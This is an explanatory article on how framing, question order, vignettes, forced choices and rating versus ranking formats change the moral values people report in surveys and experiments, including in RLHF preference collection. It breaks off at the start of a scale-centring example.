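# How wording, fictional scenarios and requests for reasons change the values people report

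## What does it mean to elicit a value, and what is a framing effect?

Value elicitation is any procedure that gets people to reveal what they consider important. Pollsters use survey questions, psychologists use moral dilemmas and short stories, and other researchers use long interviews. AI companies now elicit values too, by asking people to rate or compare a model's outputs, and they train the model on the results. With all of these methods, people's answers depend partly on how the question is asked. Some people will answer differently if the questioner changes the wording, adds a character or asks for a reason.

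The simplest case is the framing effect. A frame is the way someone presents a question or an option, and a framing effect is a difference in answers that the frame causes.

### Values, preferences and attitudes

Steinert (2023) writes in *Psychology and Value* that most psychologists use "values" to mean the broad goals, guiding principles or abstract ideals that people consider important. The most widely used theory of values is Shalom Schwartz's. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) lists six features of values. They are beliefs tied to feelings, refer to desirable goals, apply beyond any particular action or situation, and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people. Each person ranks them by importance, and the trade-off among competing values guides what the person does.

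For elicitation, the most important feature of a value is that it should apply across situations. Someone who values fairness, for example, cares about it both when splitting a restaurant bill and when thinking about taxes. An attitude is a judgement about one particular thing, such as tipping or a wealth tax. A preference is narrower than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y".

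Researchers nearly always record a preference or an attitude and infer the value from it. Steinert quotes the psychologist Kurt Lewin's explanation that nobody tries to "reach" fairness, because fairness guides behaviour without being its target. This inference is fairly uncertain. On Schwartz's account, a value's weight can depend on how relevant it is to the situation, so a person may answer two questions differently while holding the same values. Two people who both endorse loyalty or honesty may also understand it differently, or agree on what it means but disagree about how to achieve it.

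Economists have mostly distrusted asking people about their preferences. According to Fischhoff and Manski's *Elicitation of Preferences* (2000), economists put preference at the centre of their account of behaviour but, unlike psychologists, have mostly tried to infer preferences rather than elicit them.

### One question about fairness, asked four ways

Suppose two people work in a café and share a tip jar. On Saturday it holds $90. A researcher who wants to know what a respondent thinks is fair could ask in any of these ways:

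- **Bare choice.** Two café workers share a day's tips. One worked eight hours and the other four. Should they split the money equally, or by hours worked?
- **Bare choice with reasons.** The same question, followed by "Why?"
- **Story.** Mara worked eight hours on Saturday. Jon worked four, because he had to take his father to hospital at noon. Mara told him to go and covered his tables. Should they split the money equally, or by hours worked?
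- **Story with reasons.** The same story and question, followed by "Why?"

A vignette is a short description of a situation that respondents judge or act in. A rationale is the reason a respondent gives for an answer when asked "Why?"

A respondent might pick "by hours" in the bare version, which gives Mara $60 and Jon $30, but "equally" after reading the story. She may have switched from one idea of fairness to another, or she may just as well have held a single idea throughout, such as that people should be paid for the work they do unless an emergency calls them away. The bare version included no emergency, so that exception would not have applied. A rationale could help distinguish these two explanations, provided that it gives her actual reasons and that having to give it did not change her answer.

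### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment avoids this ambiguity because it changed the description and kept the facts the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. One problem described an unusual disease that was expected to kill 600 people. A group of 152 people chose between two programmes for fighting it, A and B. Another group of 155 read the same cover story and chose between programmes C and D.

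| Programme | How the problem described it | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 probability that nobody will | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that all 600 will | 78% |

Programmes A and C have the same outcome, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are also the same gamble, with a one-in-three chance that everybody lives and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. On average, the gamble saves 200 people, the same number as the sure option. Both groups therefore faced the same choice between a certain result and a risky one, yet 72% took the certain result when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 22% took it when they were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university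 faculty and physicians.

Their explanation is prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. In this theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Talk of saving people makes the lives into gains. Saving 200 then feels worth more than a third of saving 600, so the sure option beats a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Talk of deaths makes the same lives into losses. Losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-in-three chance of losing 600 feels better than losing 400 for certain, and the gamble wins. (The full theory also replaces the stated probabilities with subjective weights, which in their view adds to both tendencies.)

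This pattern violates a principle of rational choice that Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call invariance: different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. They consider it so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. In their medical example, respondents compared surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and the period after it, while all 100 radiation patients live through treatment. Others read that 10 of the surgery patients die and none of the radiation patients do. Both groups also got equivalent figures for one and five years. Radiation was favored by 18% of respondents given the survival figures and 44% of those given the mortality figures, and the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

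A framing effect does not show which answer is right. Tversky and Kahneman compare it to a hiker seeing two peaks that seem to change in relative height as the path turns. The hiker knows that at least one impression is wrong, because the mountains have true heights. Preferences have no such outside standard, and in the disease problem, they write, "it is not obvious which preferences should be abandoned". Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, goes further and asks in what sense preferences exist at all if equivalent methods of asking keep producing different ones.

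### Equivalent frames and content changes

Equivalent frames describe the same facts in different words, as "200 saved" and "400 die" do when 600 lives are at stake. A content change alters the facts, stakes or options as well as the words. When McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) gathered 109 articles on positive and negative descriptions of moral problems for *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, they left out any experiment that changed the facts of the case. Their example was a trolley problem with 5 workers in one version and 15 in the other. In a trolley problem, a runaway trolley threatens some workers, and someone could save them at a cost to others.

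Only equivalent frames show inconsistency directly. Someone who would sacrifice one worker to save fifteen but not to save five may be following a consistent rule about numbers, but only a rule that mentions the wording itself could account for picking A and then D. McDonald and colleagues treat this as a matter of reliability, because if two frames are morally equivalent and the two judgements cannot both be correct, at least one judgement is mistaken, even if nobody knows which.

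Researchers disagree about how often frames are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, and a reader might wonder whether some of them could survive anyway. Such a reader takes different information from the two descriptions, so reversing her choice between them does not show that her judgment is unreliable. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge the debate and reply that reversals between truly equivalent frames would still show unreliability. That is correct, but researchers still have to establish equivalence for each pair of descriptions.

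A story almost never passes this test. The café vignette adds an emergency, a father and Mara's permission to leave, all of which bear on what is fair. Even a blander story would include names, which lead readers to guess at age, sex and background. So when people answer a story differently from a bare question, we should first ask what they learned from the story.

### Comparing groups, comparing people

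In a between-subjects design, different people see different versions of a question, while in a within-subjects design, the same people see every version. Tversky and Kahneman used a between-subjects design for the disease problem, which is the usual choice. Of the articles McDonald and colleagues collected, 86 compared separate groups and 19 compared each person's answers to different versions.

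When separate groups see each version, participants can't compare the two, work out the purpose of the experiment and tidy up their answers. But this design also can't show that any individual gave contradictory answers. In the disease problem, nobody had the chance to choose both A and D. If the two groups were alike, between 50% and 72% of people would have done so. The lower bound is the difference between the 72% who took the sure option in one frame and the 22% who took it in the other, and the upper bound is the 72% who chose A. The gap between two groups is therefore the minimum share of people whose judgement the frame changes, and McDonald and colleagues fault an earlier review for reading such gaps as the share itself.

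A within-subjects design shows directly who switches, but people remember their first answer, and some will repeat it to look consistent. If everyone gets the bare question first and the story second, a change could also come from having thought about tips for another minute, rather than from the story. Order is then a confound, something that varies together with the factor under study and could itself explain the result. Researchers deal with this by giving half the people the story first. With separate groups, they usually assign people to versions at random, so that the students don't all get the story and the pensioners the bare question. Random assignment doesn't remove confounds inside the materials, though. If the story is also longer and sadder than the bare question, its length or sadness could explain a difference between the groups.

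To compare effects across experiments with different scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

Suppose five people read the café story and rate the fairness of an equal split on a ten-point scale as 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Five others see the bare version and rate it 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The averages are 7 and 6, and the standard deviation in each group is about 1.58. Dividing the difference in averages by the standard deviation gives d = 1/1.58, or roughly 0.63. If the standard deviation were 4, the same one-point difference would give a d of 0.25. With bell-shaped distributions, a d of 0.5 puts the average member of the higher group above about 69% of the lower group.

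Percentages can also be converted to d, commonly by multiplying the logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π. For the disease problem, 72% against 22% gives a d of about 1.2. That is not typical, since McDonald and colleagues' pooled d for moral judgements is 0.50 between subjects, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

### Why it matters in practice

Governments and courts act on elicited values. *Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, describes the use of contingent valuation to value wetlands, groundwater and forest wildlife. In this survey method, people say what they would pay for something with no market price. At the time, a court ruling was about to reshape the US rules for assessing damage to natural resources. If a change of wording changes people's answers, it can also change the figures that governments and courts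 use.

In AI the link is more direct, because the answers become part of the training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert says preference data is a proxy, which developers use because nobody can write a formula for what people want. He warns that "value" in this field can also mean a numerical estimate of future reward, and that papers do not always distinguish this from the moral meaning.

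The wording of the rating task could therefore affect the model. Developers usually ask raters which response is better, and *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) raises the possibility that this makes reward models less sensitive to harmful text than asking which is worse would. Wording has a similar effect when people choose between two holidays. They tend to pick the trip with more good features when asked which they prefer, and the one with more bad features when asked which to cancel, even when the same trip has more of both.

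Ratings of the kind used in RLHF also provide evidence. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 100 people who rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The researchers identified three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning and compared each person's two ratings. About 71% of these comparisons differed by 15 points or less, but 16.7% differed by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. Inattention could explain a single case like that, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. The evidence that the requests were equivalent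 is weaker, since it rests on a software measure of similarity and the researchers' own reading of three pairs.

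## How much do wording and order alone change moral answers?

In the disease problem, describing the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved lowered the share of people choosing the sure option by 50 percentage points. The average effect found in experiments of this kind is less than half as large, and the true average may be even smaller.

### The average effect of positive and negative wording

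McDonald and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in total. The experiments came from 109 articles, selected from 3,613. Each experiment described a moral problem in positive terms in one version and negative terms in another, with the same expected value in both. "Moral" covered harm to others, fairness, dishonesty, duties attached to a social position, and purity. They excluded studies of mood, behaviour in economic games and decisions about oneself, so choosing surgery for somebody else counted but choosing it for yourself didn't.

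The between-subjects experiments gave an average d of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57), but journals' preference for positive results probably inflates that figure. Without such a bias, small studies should scatter evenly around the average. McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with small effects, and a suspicious cluster of results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. They then used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies until the scatter is even. This added 93 studies, more than a quarter of the resulting total, and lowered the average to 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28). The correction is rough because it assumes that missing studies explain the uneven scatter, but the effects also differed a lot between experiments, which can produce the same pattern.

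For a question with two possible answers, these numbers translate into shares of people. Running the earlier conversion backwards gives the odds ratio between the two frames:

$$OR = e^{\pi d/\sqrt{3}}$$

A d of 0.50 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.5, and a d of 0.22 to about 1.5. If people are evenly divided overall, 61% choose an option in one frame and 39% in the other at d = 0.50, compared with 55% and 45% at d = 0.22. The gap is smaller when opinion is lopsided. If 90% favour an option in its more favourable frame, 78% still favour it in the less favourable one at d = 0.50, and 86% at d = 0.22. Wording effects of this size could easily decide a close question but would rarely overturn a large majority.

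The experiments that showed each person both frames gave a d of 0.67 (0.45 to 0.89). This d is the average change divided by the spread of the changes, not by the spread of the answers. If most people's two answers are close together, the changes vary little, and the same shift produces a larger d. The result therefore doesn't mean that people are more inconsistent when they see both versions.

McDonald and colleagues also checked whether the effect depended on the scenario, the participants or the setting:

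| Comparison | Average d | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Lives at stake / no lives at stake | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
| Students / non-students | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
| Online / in person | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |

In the first comparison, 85% of the 243 effects came from one scenario and its close variants. The original disease problem accounted for 116, and versions with a different catastrophe or a different number of lives accounted for another 91. The variants had almost the same average as the original, so the other 36 effects must have averaged well below 0.46, perhaps about 0.3 if each counts equally.

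The disease problem also fits awkwardly with McDonald and colleagues' rule excluding studies that asked only for a choice or a preference, because it asks which programme people would favour. The choice can fairly be called moral, since lives are at stake, but someone can pick the gamble without thinking that the sure option is wrong. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about choices between certain and risky ways of saving lives, but much weaker evidence about judgements of lying, loyalty or fairness.

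### How many people would have answered differently?

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, left out studies that asked only for a choice, including Tversky and Kahneman's, and reached a more reassuring figure. She estimated that about 80% of the moral judgements in framing experiments would have been the same under the other frame. She was responding to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable.

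She got this figure by subtraction. In one of the experiments she used, by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a serious defect he knows it may have. Participants judged three versions, in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger version came first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. Demaree-Cotton counted the 22-point difference as the share of judgements determined by order, and the remaining 78% as unaffected. She averaged the unaffected shares across the results that showed a significant effect, nearly all of them order effects, and got 80%, with individual figures from 60% to 96%. She left out comparisons with no significant effect, which would have raised the average.

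As in the disease problem, though, the gap is only the minimum share of people who would switch. In the car experiment, 12% of the first group did not rate the lie to a friend as worse. If all of them would have done so in the other order, 34% would have to switch the opposite way to produce the 22-point gap, leaving only 54% unaffected.

Demaree-Cotton explicitly assumes that people whose answer goes against the frame they saw would not change it under the other frame. This is plausible for words such as "saved" and "killed", but less obvious for order, since some people may want to match an earlier answer while others want to contrast with it. McDonald and colleagues object that a gap between groups also hides differences among people. Demaree-Cotton makes a similar point about her remaining 20%, which could mean that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are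 swayed every time. She suspects the truth is in between.

In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing on the same people. Such a test needs a baseline because people change their answers even when the question stays the same.

That baseline is fairly high. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas about causing one death to save five, then repeated them six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. About half of the ratings changed. On average, 14% crossed the middle of the scale, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse, and 54% of people switched sides on at least one dilemma. People did not seem to be reflecting and settling on a new view. In a third round, those who had changed an answer were more likely to change again, and people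 who said that reflection or discussion had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

So if researchers showed people a second frame a week after the first and 20% crossed the midpoint, most of that movement might have nothing to do with the frame. Comparing separate groups avoids this problem because random changes in both directions largely cancel out. But for the same reason, a judgement "unaffected by framing" in Demaree-Cotton's sense may still be unstable.

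### The order of the questions

Researchers can also keep the wording the same and change only the order of the questions. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested both wording and order with dilemmas in which one group of people or another would die. In the standard trolley problem, more people agreed with diverting the trolley when the description mentioned saving five workers than when it mentioned killing one. But Petrinovich and O'Neill wrote that the effects "were not always large nor did they always appear". According to Demaree-Cotton's account of their results, order affected answers to only some trolley problems, and only when similar problems came before them.

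Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers, other academics and non-academics, even though philosophers know these dilemmas well and many have settled views on them. Their trolley cases included Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway vehicle towards one person to save five, and Push, in which someone shoves a person into its path. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that 54% or 73% of the philosophers rated the paired cases as morally equivalent, depending on the order. Among those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%.

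Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone rated two trolley cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the same act went from slightly good to slightly bad. Push changed little, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People who had just condemned pushing a man tended to disapprove of the switch as well, but people who had just accepted the switch still objected to pushing. As a result, 45% rated the two cases equally when Push came first, compared with 24% when Switch came first.

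Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. The instructions asked them to think of arguments on both sides, and of "different ways of describing the case". They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other participants and were less likely overall to rate the two cases as equivalent. However, the order effect was no smaller among them.

The same participants also answered versions of the disease problem. On the first version they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when the wording was about deaths and 32% when it was about people saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who said they were experts on framing effects were no less affected by the wording. Order mattered here too. Answers to the second version moved towards those people gave under the opposite frame, apparently because the first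 answer served as an anchor.

These null results carry some weight, because the sample was large enough to detect even a small advantage for philosophers over other academics. The comparisons among types of philosopher are less certain. Specialists in ethics seemed to show a larger order effect than other philosophers, with 26% or 56% rating the trolley cases equally depending on the order, but the difference could be chance. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)*, published on Daily Nous, describes later research that adapted five biases to moral scenarios. In one scenario, a shark swam towards five people, and the question was about either those saved or those killed. The researchers found some sign that philosophers resist a few of these biases slightly better than other people do, so expertise may help a little.

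Views on general principles changed less than judgements about cases, but they still changed. In 2012, philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them, had also depended on the order of the cases. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other, which is not a detectable difference. Their views on a second principle, about harming someone face to face, did depend on which trolley cases they had read. Of those who had read about pushing a man, 22% said that harm done in this personal way was morally better than impersonal harm, compared with 32% of those who had instead read about dropping him through a trapdoor.

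### "Forbid" and "welfare"

Some of the best-known wording effects come from opinion polls. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported a poll that asked some Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. Among people with an opinion, 54% of the first group would forbid the speeches, but 75% of the second group would not allow them.

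Forbidding something and not allowing it are logically close to the same thing, but the words have different connotations in ordinary speech. "Forbid" suggests a new law and a penalty, while "allow" can suggest approval. Someone who dislikes such speeches but doesn't want the police involved might therefore say no to both questions. Her view is consistent, but neither question lets her express it. The 21-point gap probably reflects a mixture of real inconsistency and answers like hers, and the poll gives no way to separate them.

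In the second case the gap is bigger, but the two wordings are less clearly equivalent. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In the mid-1980s it began asking some people about "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". About a quarter of those asked about welfare said the country spent too little on it, compared with nearly two-thirds of those asked about assistance to the poor.

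"Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" refer to different spending. Americans use "welfare" mainly for cash benefits, and many associate it with particular programmes and with ideas about who receives them. "Assistance to the poor" could include food, housing, medical care or job training. Somebody who wants more spent on clinics and less on cash payments can give different answers to the two questions without contradiction. Switching the phrases is therefore better described as changing the content of the question than as reframing it, and the gap of about 40 points does not measure how easily words alone move people. The gap is still a serious problem for anyone reporting what the public thinks about helping the poor, because a pollster has to choose one phrase.

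### Changing the question put to AI annotators

Anyone who collects human feedback for AI training faces the same choice. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested it in a simple computer game about driving a delivery vehicle across a grid. They taught participants how the game awards points, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes.

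An algorithm that learns from such comparisons needs a preference model, an assumption about how people turn what they want into choices. The most common one assumes that people add up the points earned within each route. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the totals, then

$$P(\text{route 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

An alternative model replaces each route's total with its regret, the number of points lost by not making the best decisions. Suppose that each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and the destination earns 50. One route makes three moves away from the destination and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. Another makes three moves straight towards it, for a total of −3. Under the first model, a person prefers the route with the coins with a probability of about 88%. But the detour adds six moves to the whole journey and gains only two coins, so its regret is 4 points and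 the direct route's is zero. Under the second model, a person prefers the direct route with a probability of about 98%. An algorithm that assumes the wrong model would draw the wrong conclusion from a person's answer.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three conditions, with nine people in each, and changed only the question:

- The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"
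- A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers meant to focus attention on the points within each route.
- A third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which they meant to bring answers closer to regret.

The question about immediate outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect (p < 0.05), moving people's choices towards the points-total model. The question about decision-making moved choices slightly towards regret, but the change was not statistically significant. People's choices already tended to follow regret without prompting, so that question had less room to move them that way.

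The researchers then trained reward models on the answers and tested how well a vehicle drove when maximising the learned reward. They scored the driving on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is the best possible, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. Answers to each of the two new questions, when used with the matching preference model, produced near-optimal driving more often than answers to the control question did. The researchers judged this from the pattern of results, without a significance test. Each condition also had only nine people, and each person compared many routes, so a couple of unusual participants could have had a large influence.

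These three questions are not equivalent frames, since a person can prefer a route whose immediate outcomes are worse. But everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers, unlike those in most studies of values, knew what participants were trying to achieve and could hold that goal fixed while the answers changed. They suggest that developers make use of the wording's effect by choosing a question that fits the assumptions of their algorithm.

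Choosing the wording may take some trial and error. In a follow-up with ten people per condition, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place on the grid. They reused the question about decision-making and added a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to steer people towards a third model, which counts both the points within a route and where the vehicle ends up. Neither question shifted answers significantly towards its intended model, though the new one shifted them significantly towards regret.

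## How do the answer options and rating scales shape the values recorded?

Respondents have to fit their views into the answers on offer, whether those are two buttons, a list to put in order or a six-point scale. If a view doesn't fit, researchers may miss it or record it as a different view.

### The Moral Machine

A forced choice is a question that allows only the listed options, with no compromise or refusal. A well-known example is the online game about self-driving cars described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each scenario showed a car about to crash and the outcomes of staying on course and swerving. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including how many people would die, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether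 they were crossing the road legally.

The researchers then estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over all the others. The largest effects favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of survival was 0.49 higher for the young than for the old. Since one group had to die, players must have spared the younger one about three times in four. Women, fitter people and people of higher status had smaller advantages. Awad and colleagues noted that the preference for the young conflicts with rules proposed by a German ethics commission in 2017, which prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. They did not think that policymakers had to follow the public, but warned of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

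In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that players could not ask for equal treatment. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to two versions of a simpler survey. The first group had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The second group could also answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. About 80% of the second group also chose equal treatment for children and elderly people, and it was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

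The preference for women doesn't appear to come from the forced choice alone. If the 97.9% who wanted equal treatment had no leaning and picked at random when forced, half of them would have saved women. Even if the other 2.1% all saved women too, the total would have been about 51%. The actual figure was 87.7%, so most people who want equal treatment must also lean towards women when they have to choose. Both answers can be sincere, but a researcher would be wrong to treat the leaning as an instruction to car makers.

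Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in both of the original options but not in the equal-treatment option, which could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the equal-treatment option said that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study on half of the questions. Some of that drop may come from the change of sample, from roughly representative groups in two countries to an American online panel. But even with "kill" in the option, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. The main exception was crossing illegally, where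 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The objection therefore casts doubt on the size of the majorities, but not on the finding that most people want cars to ignore gender and status.

### What a forced choice leaves out

In the café example, the respondent had to choose between splitting the $90 equally and splitting it by hours. Several different views could lead her to click "equally":

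- She may be indifferent and click on whichever option comes first.
- She may want a compromise, such as dividing half the money equally and half by hours, which would give Mara $52.50 and Jon $37.50.
- She may think that an outsider shouldn't decide, and would refuse to answer if she could.
- She may prefer something that isn't on the list, such as letting Mara choose, because Mara covered the tables. (Missing options were also a problem in CrowdKing, an eight-person study of stories and reasons.)

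Adding options also has a drawback. Someone who finds a trade-off unpleasant can use "treat them equally" to avoid it, even if she has a view about what should happen when equal treatment is impossible. Awad and colleagues make a similar argument in defence of the Moral Machine, which they say measures how much people care about each factor when it conflicts with others. They add that players who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, since every scenario varied at least two factors. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. This is a fair point, but players would have had to apply a policy consistently across 13 scenarios when nobody had asked them to think in terms of policies. A better design would offer equal treatment and then ask the people who choose it what the car should do if it has to pick.

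### When choices and ratings disagree

After 13 decisions in the Moral Machine, players could also rate each of the nine factors with a slider. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and players could set it to the middle to value both equally. Awad and colleagues analysed the settings of 585,531 players. Most of the results matched the choices, with players still favouring young people, larger groups, humans and people crossing legally. For sex and fitness, where the choices had shown only weak preferences, the most common setting was equality.

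Social status was the exception. In the scenarios, players tended to save high-status characters over low-status ones, but on the slider they preferred to treat them equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices may reflect an implicit bias that players would not want a car to act on. Each slider started at a position estimated from the player's own choices, and at least one slider was moved by only about a third of players. This would tend to make the two tasks agree, so the disagreement about status is probably real.

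This is the closest the Moral Machine comes to a preference reversal, in which people put A above B when asked one way and B above A when asked another. The classic examples involve bets. Offered an 8-in-9 chance of $4 or a 1-in-9 chance of $40, many people choose the likely $4. But if they own both bets and have to name a selling price for each, many ask more for the chance of $40. A price is a kind of rating, in dollars, and people seem to focus on the size of the prize when naming one and on the odds when choosing. Neither task is obviously the right way to find out which bet a person prefers.

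### Rating values or ranking them

A similar problem arises when researchers ask about values directly. They can ask people to rate each value separately or rank them against each other. In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick (1985) compared these methods using an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey. Respondents were given 13 qualities a child might have, such as honesty, obedience, good manners and curiosity. Some picked the three most desirable and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. Others rated every quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

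*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a longer report on the experiment, gives results for 973 parents. Ranking and rating put the 13 qualities in nearly the same average order, with honesty at the top and a rank correlation of 0.966. But among parents who ranked the qualities, those who put more weight on self-direction (such as curiosity and good judgement) put less on conformity (such as obedience and neatness), while among parents who rated them, scores on the two were positively correlated (0.678).

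Rating and ranking each skew the data in their own way. Some people rate nearly everything as extremely important and others rarely give high marks, so people who rate one quality highly tend to rate the others highly too. In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) removed people who avoided hard choices by rating all the qualities about equally highly. The remaining ratings then gave results much like those from rankings, and Krosnick and Alwin concluded that ranking may be the better method.

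Ranking, however, forces a parent who moves obedience up to move something else down. With 13 qualities whose scores vary equally, this alone makes the average correlation between two qualities −1/12. This small correlation grows when researchers add qualities together. If every quality on the list belonged to either self-direction or conformity, the two totals would correlate at exactly −1, whatever parents believed. The report's statistical model allows for this dependence, but no model can recover what a parent would have said if she could have called self-direction and conformity equally important.

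The report also favours ranking because education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in parents' position between self-direction and conformity when parents ranked the qualities, and 27% when they rated them. This is reasonable evidence if these characteristics shape parents' values, but education may also affect how well people cope with the difficult task of ranking 13 items. In 1984 the General Social Survey showed some respondents the list in its usual order and others the list in reverse. When "Has good manners" came first, 26% of people put it in their top three; when it came last, 10% did. The effect of order was generally stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, who may have settled for the first acceptable answers they read.

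### Schwartz's value words and portraits

Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values came up earlier, has developed two kinds of questionnaire. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) explains how they work and the assumptions behind them.

In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents read a list of abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth", each with a short explanation. They choose the most and least important, then use those as reference points to rate the rest from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not at all important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The survey therefore combines ranking with rating. It assumes that people have already put their values into abstract terms and can report them accurately.

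The Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes a series of people. One portrait, "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", represents conformity. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and researchers average the answers to the portraits that represent the same value. This method depends on people being able to recognise their values in somebody else, even if they have never named them. Most people take four to eight minutes to rate 40 portraits, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for the 57 abstract terms. The portraits are also easier to use online.

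Both questionnaires leave out specific situations because values are supposed to apply across them, but respondents may imagine one anyway. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews that tested new portraits for the European Social Survey. Some Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as the person they were before the war or the person they had become, so the researchers added the word "now" to the instructions. The new portraits are also shorter and gender-neutral, and some have changed in content. An old portrait for conformity described someone who thinks people should do as they're told and follow rules even when nobody is watching, while the new one describes someone for whom it is important "never to violate rules or regulations". A person could be strict about her own conduct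 without expecting obedience from everyone else. Sommer and colleagues warn against comparing old and new scores directly.

### Correcting for how people use a scale

Because people use rating scales differently, researchers usually adjust the scores. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends subtracting each person's average rating across all items from their score for each value:

$$\text{centred score} = \text{score for the value} - \text{person's average rating}$$

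Suppose that Ana gives high ratings to most of the portraits and Ben gives few:

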